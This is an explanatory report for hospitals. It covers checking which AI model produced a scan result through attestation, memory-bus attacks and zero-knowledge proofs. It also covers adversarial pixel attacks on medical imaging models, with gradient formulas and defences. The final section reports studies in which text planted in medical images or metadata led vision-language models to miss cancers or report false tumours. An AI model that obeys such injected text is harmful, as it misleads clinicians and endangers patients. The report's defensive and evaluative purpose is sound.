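Attestation appeals to hospitals because it is meant to spare them from having to trust the company that operates the server. An attack published in 2025 weakened this argument. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how someone with physical access can observe the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and could then sign false statements about unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work outside the protected area.

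*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and a related one to how current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeats. Fixing this requires new hardware. Security notices from Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) treat such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. Physical access isn't always necessary, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

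The hospital therefore has to ask who can open the server. If the AI supplier rents machines in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, the supplier's staff normally can't physically reach the memory, so attestation remains fairly good evidence of what the supplier ran. Attestation is much weaker evidence if the supplier keeps the servers in its own building, because the company being checked could carry out the attack itself.

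Chuang and colleagues describe two partial remedies: verifying that the server is in a secure location, or accepting quotes only from listed processors known to be in one. With such a list, a key stolen from a processor elsewhere would be useless. The hospital would still have to trust the data centre, though attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

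A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, such as the model's weights. The hospital doesn't need to trust the supplier's hardware, because a false proof would fail wherever someone made it. For the nodule model, it would work like this:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them.
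2. Software translates the model into a very long list of equations, known as an arithmetic circuit. Additions and multiplications translate directly. For functions such as exponentials, the software uses a table of permitted pairs of inputs and outputs.
3. The supplier runs the model on the CT and keeps every intermediate value.
4. From these values, the supplier computes a proof that all the equations hold for the committed weights, this scan and this result.
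5. The hospital verifies the proof and confirms that it refers to the scan it sent. It also compares the commitment with the approved model's, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) includes in its verification procedure.

It may seem odd that a short proof can cover billions of calculations. One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30. In each round the supplier sends a simple polynomial and the verifier picks a random point at which to test it. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points. If the verifier chooses from an enormous range of numbers, a supplier with a false polynomial will almost certainly fail. (In practice, software usually derives the random points from a hash, so the hospital doesn't have to take part while the supplier computes the proof.)

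Producing the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and these values together can take up far more memory than the model.

### Proving times for image models

Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, built a general proof system and tested it on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory. The test models included ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, and 3D-UNet, which outlines kidneys and tumours in 3D scans. *Bionetta* (2025) describes a faster system and compares it with the established EZKL. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Application of ZKML for Unpredictive Epidemic Response*, tested a small network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal.

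| Model | Proof system | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ZKTorch | 1 h 45 min | 85 KB | 63 s |
| 3D-UNet | ZKTorch | 6.6 days | 1.4 MB | 4 h |
| ResNet18 | Bionetta | 14.1 s | 0.88 KB | 0.015 s |
| MobileNetV2 | Bionetta | 24.5 s | 0.88 KB | 0.018 s |
| ResNet18 | EZKL | 1 h 54 min | 180 KB | Not given here |
| Chest X-ray network | zkml | 26 min | Not reported | 0.011 s |

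The systems differ in design and hardware, so the table shows only how widely their figures vary. Some proving times in *Bionetta* were estimated from the number of equations, not measured.

For the lung-nodule model, 3D-UNet is the most relevant comparison. Its input was a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, or about 2.1 million. A chest CT with 157 million voxels is 75 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion, proving one scan's result would take about 16 months. A real detector would probably resample the scan and search only inside the lungs, but even a tenth of that time would be too long for a diagnosis. The four-hour verification is another problem, because anyone allowed to hold the weights could rerun the model much faster.

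The chest X-ray network has only three convolution layers and took 54 milliseconds to analyse an image without a proof. Proving the result took about 29,000 times as long, or 26 minutes, and a hospital would have to wait for the proof before it could verify the result. Seo and colleagues overlook this wait when they conclude that fast verification makes the method suitable for real-time use.

A proof system designed for 3D medical models might be far faster than ZKTorch. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, which was designed for language models, can prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a single GPU, and 3D-UNet has only 19 million parameters. The system would still have to handle the huge number of intermediate values that a scan produces. There can also be a trade-off between proving time and proof size. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based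 Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a system called Mystique proves the image model ResNet-101 in 262 seconds, but the proof takes up 0.99 gigabytes.

No commercial service is known to have adopted these proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered them.

ZKTorch relies on public numbers that a group of people generate in advance. The hospital still has to trust that at least one member of the group is honest, because if all of them colluded they could forge proofs. Someone also has to check that the equations describe the approved model correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong equations doesn't show that the approved model ran.

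### Converting the model to whole numbers

AI models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, but proof systems need whole numbers. The software therefore multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 1,024, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 749, which represents 0.73145. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so the software must then divide by 1,024 and round again. Small rounding errors can build up over many layers.

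Conversion seems to have little effect on average accuracy. In the ZKTorch tests, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.46% to 76.04%, and 3D-UNet's score for outlining tumours went from 78.87% to 78.88%. The chest X-ray network's accuracy was 88.2% before conversion and 87% to 88% after.

An average can hide changes that matter to an individual patient. If the nodule scores 0.5003 in the original model and 0.4998 in the converted one, a threshold of 0.5 removes it from the report. Seo and colleagues found identical answers before and after conversion, but list only ten X-rays for this comparison. As with quantised weights, the supplier should validate the converted version and use it for the diagnosis itself.

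### Running the calculation again

The simplest check is for someone else to run the approved model on the same image array and compare the results. That person needs the weights, so a supplier that keeps them secret would have to let an independent auditor run the check.

The auditor can repeat the analysis on a random sample of scans instead of all of them. Suppose the service analyses 10,000 scans a year and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1,000 of them. If the auditor samples 2% of all scans, about 20 of the substituted ones should be included. The service must not know in advance which scans the auditor will choose. Sampling works well for detecting routine substitution, but a 2% sample would miss a single targeted substitution 98% of the time.

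Two runs of the same model on the same image may also differ slightly without any tampering, because of rounding, which can likewise change the hash of a converted scan. The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different GPUs, and sometimes the same GPU on two occasions, split long sums differently.

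The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, such as a difference of 0.0001 in a nodule's score. If the tolerance is too small, services that ran the correct model will fail, but if it is too large, a supplier might pass with a cheaper, quantised model. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of additions no longer affects the result. Software that fixes the order of operations can also help, though it usually runs more slowly.

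Xia and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which several providers run the same model and a referee settles disagreements. It works as long as at least one provider is honest. The referee can find the first step at which two providers' intermediate results differ and repeat only that step. The calculations must also be exactly reproducible, or rounding differences would cause disputes between honest providers.

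### Freivalds' check

Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and checking a product is far cheaper than computing it. Suppose a server claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of whole numbers. The ordinary method needs 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 1 billion, multiplications. Freivalds' check works with a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, and tests whether

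*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes 1 million multiplications. Each round of the check does this three times, to compute *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, so a round takes about 3 million.

Here is a small example:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], claimed *C* = [19 22; 43 51]

The semicolons separate the rows. The last number should be 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the check does not detect it.

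A wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each round. If an entry of *C* is wrong, switching its multiplier in *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can't be zero in both cases. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the original work. The server mustn't know *r* before it commits to *C*, or it could construct a wrong answer that passes.

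A trusted execution environment without a protected GPU could send the large multiplications to a fast, untrusted GPU, use this check to verify the products, and do the remaining steps itself. Slalom, a system published in 2019, works this way. A hospital would find it harder to run the check directly, because it would need the weights and all the intermediate matrices. With floating-point numbers, the check also needs a tolerance for rounding error.

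Checking only a small part of the calculation takes even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. For the language model Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification about 12, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and had to include the weights along the path. The method assumes that a different model's internal values can be distinguished from those of the approved model. This assumption is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee and would have to be tested separately for a nodule detector.

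### Which evidence suits a hospital

| Evidence | What the hospital must trust | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Chip makers, the measured software and whoever can open the server | About 1–3% in well-configured language models | Probably short, but unmeasured for CT |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the equations and sometimes a set-up | About 29,000 times the plain run for the X-ray network | Seconds to days |
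| Full recomputation | An independent party with the weights | One extra run per checked scan | None if the audit comes later |
| Partial check | An assumption about how models differ | Small in one language-model test | Milliseconds in that test |

For routine scans, remote attestation is currently the only one of these methods that could plausibly accompany every result without much delay. Despite the memory attacks, it would reveal when a service had loaded an old model by mistake, and a dishonest supplier would have to do considerably more than change a setting to hide which model ran. An auditor could also rerun the model on a random sample of scans, a check that doesn't depend on the chip makers.

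Cryptographic proofs might first be useful in disputes. If a patient goes to court months after a scan, the supplier could still produce a proof, provided the service signs a record of the input hash, model commitment and result for every scan, and someone keeps the scan and weights. A delay of 6.6 days would then be acceptable. The supplier would have to plan ahead, because the model would need to have run in whole-number form from the start.

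### Genuine images and correct answers

None of this evidence shows that the diagnosis is correct or that the scan is genuine. A proof can be valid even if the approved model missed a nodule or analysed a forged scan. A model with a backdoor would also pass verification, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights.

If a hospital's scanners sign their images, the protected software could verify those signatures before conversion and include the outcome of that check in the signed statement, or quote. This could reduce the risk of forgery by linking the model's result to what the scanner produced.

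## Testing whether small image changes alter the diagnosis

The model may miss the nodule in the follow-up CT even if every check so far succeeds, confirming that the scanner's signatures are valid, the conversion was correct, and the approved model produced the result. This can happen if the scan is an adversarial example, an image whose pixels someone has deliberately changed too slightly for a radiologist to notice. Noise, a lower radiation dose or a new scanner can also change the answer without anyone intending it.

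### How tiny changes add up

A model combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so changes that are negligible one by one can have a large total effect. Take a very simple model that multiplies each pixel of a 224 × 224 image by a weight and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone shifts each of the 50,176 pixels by one grey level (1/255) in whichever direction lowers the score, the score drops by

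50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

A score of 1, which might represent a 73% probability of cancer, falls to −0.97, or about 27%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. A model that tolerates ordinary noise can therefore still fail on a carefully chosen change.

Real networks are more complicated, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers generally think small image changes can alter a network's output because parts of the network behave like this sum.

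Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, altered training images very slightly so that a model gave a randomly chosen wrong answer for each. They then trained a new model on the altered images, using those wrong answers as labels. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a doctor, yet the new model classified 81.6% of genuine chest X-rays correctly as pneumonia or normal, where guessing gives 50%. It must have learned from patterns too faint for people to see, which evidently carry real diagnostic information. Nothing in ordinary training prevents a model from using these patterns, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

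### Searching for the most harmful change

Let loss(*x*, *y*) be the model's error on image *x* when the right answer is *y*. The attacker looks for an altered image *x*′ that

maximises loss(*x*′, *y*), while no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*

The limit *ε* is meant to keep the change invisible. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, describe the usual ways to search. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

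*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇loss(*x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the error. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel changes by the full *ε*, as in the simple model above.

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit and takes many small steps of size *α*, computing the gradient again each time:

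*x*(next) = clip[*x*(now) + *α* · sign(∇loss(*x*(now), *y*))]

Here "clip" moves any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of *ε*/10.

An attacker can compute these gradients only with full access to the model, including its weights. With query-only access, the attacker submits images, sees the answers and has to find a harmful change by trial and error. An attacker who can't even do that may train a substitute model, attack the substitute and hope that the altered image also misleads the real one. This last method is a transfer attack. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, point out that it works less well when the two models differ in design or training data. (Researchers usually call full access "white-box" and group the other two as "black-box".)

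### Easy to attack, and at first easy to detect

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer, modelled on well-known medical systems of the time. They attacked each classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five grey levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. For the transfer test, they computed the changes on a second, independently trained model with the same architecture.

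| Images | Accuracy without attack | Full access | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Skin photographs | 87.6% | 0.0% | 37.9% |

The transfer results are probably near the high end of what an attacker could achieve, since a real attacker might not know the architecture. However, most medical classifiers at the time used one of a few public designs, which made the architecture easier to guess.

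Ma and colleagues attacked the same three kinds of image, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% on retina photographs and X-rays, and to 0.4% on skin photographs. According to the paper, attacks on everyday photographs often need changes of more than 8/255. Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of medical models mainly to the use of very large networks for fairly simple tasks.

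They also found that a detector examining the model's internal features could separate attacked images from genuine ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 on all three kinds of image. The attacks altered pixels far outside the diseased area and pushed the features well away from their normal range.

But nobody in that experiment had tried to evade the detector. Yao, He and colleagues (2020) adapted their attacks to do this in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, with image changes limited to 1/256. Detectors that had been almost perfect became much worse, and several did worse than guessing. Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks are easy to detect therefore applies to the attacks they tested, and a hospital can't rely on it against an attacker who knows about the detector.

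### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models remain vulnerable to small image changes. Mouton and colleagues trained classifiers on five kinds of medical image, then attacked them with full access to the models and a limit of 4/255 on the image changes. None of the normally trained models kept more than 0.04% accuracy. The images were only 32 pixels wide. The researchers expect similar trends at higher resolution but haven't confirmed this.

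Foundation models create a further risk because many products may share one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, developed a single faint noise pattern against UNI2-h, a model for tissue slides. They added the same pattern to every test image, so an attacker who had it wouldn't need to compute a new one for each patient. The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 12.3%, close to guessing among nine tissue types. It also worked on foundation models that the team had not used to develop it.

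Attacks can also distort the outline that a model draws around a nodule. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) describes two query-only attacks on a model that does this for the thyroid, a gland in the neck. The table gives the results as Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct outline. Dice is calculated the same way as the F1 score, and 1 means a perfect match.

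| Model | Access | Largest pixel change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scan classifier | Full | 4/255 | 82.9% | At most 0.04% |
| Tissue classifier, 32-pixel images | Full | 4/255 | 88.6% | At most 0.04% |
| Virchow2 (tissue) | Transfer | Faint fixed pattern | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath (tissue) | Transfer | Faint fixed pattern | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| Thyroid outlines, first attack | Queries | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
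| Thyroid outlines, second attack | Queries | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The first thyroid attack changed some pixels by more than a quarter of the range from black to white, assuming the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. That isn't small by the usual measure, although the image as a whole stayed very similar. The drop in the Dice score ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 between clips.

There is less evidence about CT. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites a study in which changes of 0.004, or roughly one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT and 6.4% on MRI. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), invisible changes of 0.01 misled a CT model, but engineers use that model to help choose scanner settings, not to diagnose patients. None of these studies tested an attack on a commercial lung-nodule detector.

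Vision-language models are vulnerable too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks reduced the accuracy of medical models with ordinary fine-tuning to about 25%. Keeping the weights secret helps only partly. The transfer attack in *When Background Matters* (2026) affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights Google does not publish. The attack scored 0.408 on the paper's own scale of success, compared with 0.274 for earlier methods, though it was more successful against open models.

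A high success rate can overstate an attack's effect. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models in 3,500 combinations of dataset, attack and limit on image change. On chest X-rays, transfer attacks between models of one common type succeeded 52.8% of the time. But the models had been trained on everyday photographs and not adapted to medical images, and the study counted any wrong answer as a success. Many of those answers would presumably have been wrong without an attack.

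### Why a weak attack proves little

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so its accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. For skin photographs, Ma and colleagues measured 30% accuracy after the one-step attack and 0.4% after PGD, using the same model, images and limit on the size of the changes. A supplier who had run only the one-step attack would have reported a partly robust model.

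*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested robustness to altered images with only a one-step attack, and accuracy fell by up to 20% when each pixel could change by at most 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker remove most of the contrast from an image, and a strong attack should succeed almost every time. The drop was probably modest more because the attack was weak than because the models are robust.

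A defence can also make a strong attack fail without removing the harmful images. Suppose the supplier's software rounds each pixel value before passing it to the model. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. An attacker can still find the harmful images by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, or by attacking a substitute model. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that quickly broke a series of promising defences of this kind.

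### A test plan for the nodule model

The supplier has to do much of this testing because it holds the weights. A hospital can ask for the results and run the fifth step on its own scans.

1. **State the adversary.** The plan should say who might alter the image, what access they have and what they want. Hiding a nodule and adding one are separate goals, and a model may resist one better than the other.
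2. **Choose the limits with radiologists.** The nodule software described earlier maps 1,400 HU onto a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 4/255 is about 22 HU, which is within the ordinary noise of many low-dose chest CTs. Radiologists can compare original and altered scans and decide which changes ought not to affect a diagnosis.
3. **Run several attacks.** These should include PGD with many steps and random starts, a query-only attack and a transfer attack. If the product has a defence, the testers need an attack designed to get around it. A very large limit is a useful sanity check, because if the attack fails even then, something is wrong with the test.
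4. **Report results by disease and patient group.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 test scans contain ground-glass nodules and a change makes the model miss 20 of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but the model has lost 40% of these nodules. The same applies to small nodules, women and men, or patients of different sizes.
5. **Test natural changes separately.** Noise, motion, dose and scanner type each need their own result.

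A limit on pixel changes is convenient, but it excludes many changes that could plausibly occur in a real image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues for using an image generator to search for realistic X-rays that mislead the diagnostic model. This covers a wider range of changes, but someone must then confirm that the generator hasn't changed the disease shown, because if it has, a different diagnosis may be correct.

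The image changes tested in the fifth step should be physically realistic. Halving the radiation dose raises CT noise by a factor of about 1.4, so noise of 20 HU becomes about 28 HU. It is more realistic to add this noise to the scanner's raw measurements and reconstruct them again than to add random values to the finished slices, because reconstruction spreads noise over neighbouring pixels. Reconstructing the same raw data with a sharper or smoother kernel can show how much the model depends on that setting. The best evidence about a change of scanner comes from people who have been scanned on both machines.

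*MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 40 kinds of degradation to eight types of medical image, and 28 of them are specific to a type of image. These 28 caused most of the worst failures in outlining organs and lesions, so a generic test with blur and noise could miss the main problems. Models fine-tuned through a small add-on (a method called LoRA) lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones.

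### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. Mouton and colleagues used a common version that minimises

error on the clean image + *β* × difference between the answers for the clean and attacked images

A larger *β* puts more weight on stable answers. Models trained with *β* at 5 and PGD attacks of up to 4/255 kept 57% to 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks with the same limit. The normally trained models had kept almost none.

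This lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On tissue images, for example, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Robust models are also less accurate on everyday photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that they reach 50% to 84% accuracy on clean images from the ImageNet collection, compared with 93.6% for its ordinary reference model.

Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical problem, because the hospital would accept more wrong diagnoses every day to protect against an attack that may never come. A rough calculation shows how lopsided the trade can be. Suppose adversarial training costs 10 points on ordinary scans and raises accuracy on attacked scans from 0% to 65%. If *p* is the share of scans that someone has attacked, the number of errors breaks even when

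0.10 × (1 − *p*) = 0.65 × *p*

which gives *p* ≈ 13%. If the cost were only 2 points, the break-even share would still be about 3%. No hospital is known to face anything like that, though the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful.

Adversarial training may be more valuable for handling unintended image changes than deliberate ones. When Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar effects, accuracy on retina scans was 27.7% for the normally trained model and 60.9% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training helped on four of the five kinds of image. However, the researchers didn't try including blurred and noisy images in ordinary training, which takes less computation and might have closed much of the gap.

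*SafeMed-R1* reports that adversarial fine-tuning raised the accuracy of vision-language models under PGD attacks from about 25% to between 82% and 84%. This result applies to PGD, so the models should also be tested against attacks that differ from those used in training.

### Cleaning the image first

Another approach, input purification, tries to remove the attacker's changes before inference. Simple versions blur, compress or denoise the image. More elaborate ones add enough random noise to mask the attack, then have a generative model reconstruct a clean image.

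*Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* reports that simple image cleaning recovered at most 36% of the loss from the first attack, which would raise the Dice score from 0.47 to about 0.57. The cleaning hardly affected performance on unaltered images, but produced no statistically significant recovery from the second attack. A supplier who had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the defence.

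*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that cleaning and detection offer no guarantee when they miss the attacker's changes. Cleaning can also remove a small lesion, as in Cuocolo's example, and a generative model trained mostly on healthy lungs might replace a nodule with healthy tissue. The supplier would have to test the model on cleaned scans of real patients with small nodules before using it.

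### A guarantee within a small radius

The defences above have only been tested by experiment, so a new attack could still defeat them. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

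Let *pA* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy of the image, and *pB* the probability that it gives the second most common answer. Suppose an attacker changes the image by a distance *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The aim is to find how large *r* can be before the second answer might become the most common.

1. Noisy copies of the altered image follow the same distribution as before, with its centre moved by *r*. The worst possible model is one whose top answer loses as much probability as it can from this move.
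2. A standard result in statistics (the Neyman–Pearson lemma) shows what that model looks like. It gives the top answer on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Only the noise in that one direction matters.
3. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Before the change, the boundary lies at a distance *σ*Φ⁻¹(*pA*) from the centre. The change moves the centre *r* closer to it, so the probability of the top answer falls to, at worst, Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/*σ*).
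4. By the same argument, the probability of the runner-up rises to, at most, Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/*σ*).
5. The top answer still wins as long as Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *r*/*σ* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *r*/*σ*. Solving for *r* gives the radius within which the answer can't change:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

With *σ* = 0.25, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.326 and −2.326, so

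*R* = 0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58

If the attacker spreads this change evenly over a 224 × 224 image, each pixel can move by 0.58/224 ≈ 0.0026, or about 0.7 grey levels out of 255. No attack within that radius can change the answer. But the 4/255 limit in Mouton and colleagues' experiments would allow a change about six times as large on an image of this size.

Even this small guarantee requires a lot of noise. A *σ* of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, or 350 HU on the nodule software's scale. The ground-glass nodule in the earlier example was only 250 HU denser than the lung around it, so the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel would exceed the contrast. The model would have to learn to find nodules in very noisy scans, and would probably miss more of them.

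The software also has to estimate *pA* by sampling. Showing with 99.9% confidence that *pA* is at least 0.99 requires 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer. If one run on a CT took 30 seconds, the 688 runs would take almost six hours on a single machine.

The guarantee doesn't cover a forged nodule. Adding a small solid nodule to one slice by raising 25 pixels from 0.11 to 0.74 on the model's scale changes the image by a total distance of √25 × 0.63 = 3.15, more than five times *R*. Raising *R* enough to include such a change would be worse, because the model would then have to give the same answer with and without a visible nodule. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the smoothed model misses a real nodule, the certificate covers that wrong answer too.

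### Would anyone bother?

A common objection to this work is that an attacker who can edit a scan's pixels has simpler options. An intruder in the PACS could insert a forged nodule, which deceives the radiologist as well as the model, or change the number in the report. An adversarial example misleads only the model, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently may still find a nodule the model missed. The strongest adversarial attacks also require the model's weights or a good substitute. The objection seems right for an intruder who wants to harm a particular patient.

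Finlayson and colleagues consider a different attacker, someone who submits their own images and profits from the model's output. They describe a dermatologist in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model to confirm each skin cancer before paying, such a doctor could add faint noise to photographs of borderline spots until the model called them malignant. The doctor wouldn't need to break into any system, because the doctor takes the photographs. A company running a drug trial could similarly alter chest CTs if a model measured whether the tumours had shrunk.

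These people could also submit someone else's images. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with earlier ones from the same patient, or search for duplicates from other patients. An adversarial example passes both checks because it is still a picture of the right patient. It is also harder to detect than a forged lesion, because a second doctor who examined the patient would find the spot shown in the photograph.

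The reply is convincing for payment and drug trials, but its examples were hypothetical and there is still no public case of such fraud. The reply also depends on a model making the decision without a doctor looking closely. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't completely solve the problem, though, because borderline cases are the hardest for a reviewer to dispute.

Signing images at the point of capture would stop a doctor from altering the file afterwards, provided the insurer insisted on the signature, but it wouldn't stop changes made before capture. In a separate experiment, Finlayson and colleagues added a visible patch with a computed pattern to each image, and accuracy fell below 10% even when they had developed the patch on a different model. The patch works on any image, so they suggest that someone could attach one to a camera lens. The camera would then sign a picture that already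 contained the patch.

For the patient with the lung nodule, a radiologist reads the scan and nobody involved profits from a wrong answer, so the hospital should prioritize testing the effects of changes in noise, dose and scanner, which will certainly occur. An insurer that plans to approve claims automatically also needs the adversarial tests, preferably run by someone other than the supplier.

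## Extra checks for models that read both images and text

Unlike the nodule model, a vision-language model accepts text as well as images, so a hospital could ask it to describe the follow-up CT or draft the report. This creates two new problems. The model can treat words in the image or its metadata as instructions, and it can answer from the wording of the question without using the image.

### Prompt injection through medical images

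A vision-language model turns the hospital's request and the image into one sequence of numbers, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the hospital's instructions from the material the model should examine. The model may therefore follow instructions that someone has written into a CT slice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It requires no access to the model's weights, unlike gradient-based methods of making adversarial examples.

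*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 594 attacks. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers planted text instructing the model to describe the organ as healthy. They put it in the written request, in the image itself or in another image sent just before, and varied its size and contrast.

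| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Answers with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

Text in the preceding image did less harm than text in the request or the image itself. Faint text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. On CT images, injection raised the miss rate by an average of 58 percentage points, but that average comes from only three images. Every patient had cancer, so the study tested only whether text could hide disease.

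### Repeats on newer models

All four models are now out of date, but newer ones still have the same problem. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 close-up images of skin, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The models diagnosed 58% to 62% of the unaltered images correctly. The researchers then added a single word giving the wrong diagnosis in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata, or in both. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.9%.

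Guessing would have given 50%, so the models evidently followed the planted word almost every time. Their stated confidence did not fall, and repeating the question nearly always produced the same wrong answer. The experiment was a worst case because the attacker had to know the true diagnosis to plant its opposite. A false label is not quite an instruction, and a hurried doctor might also believe one.

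Text in an image can make a model report disease that isn't there, as well as miss disease that is. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. When the image contained a visible false report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain. With text that people could not see, the median false-alarm rate was 84%.

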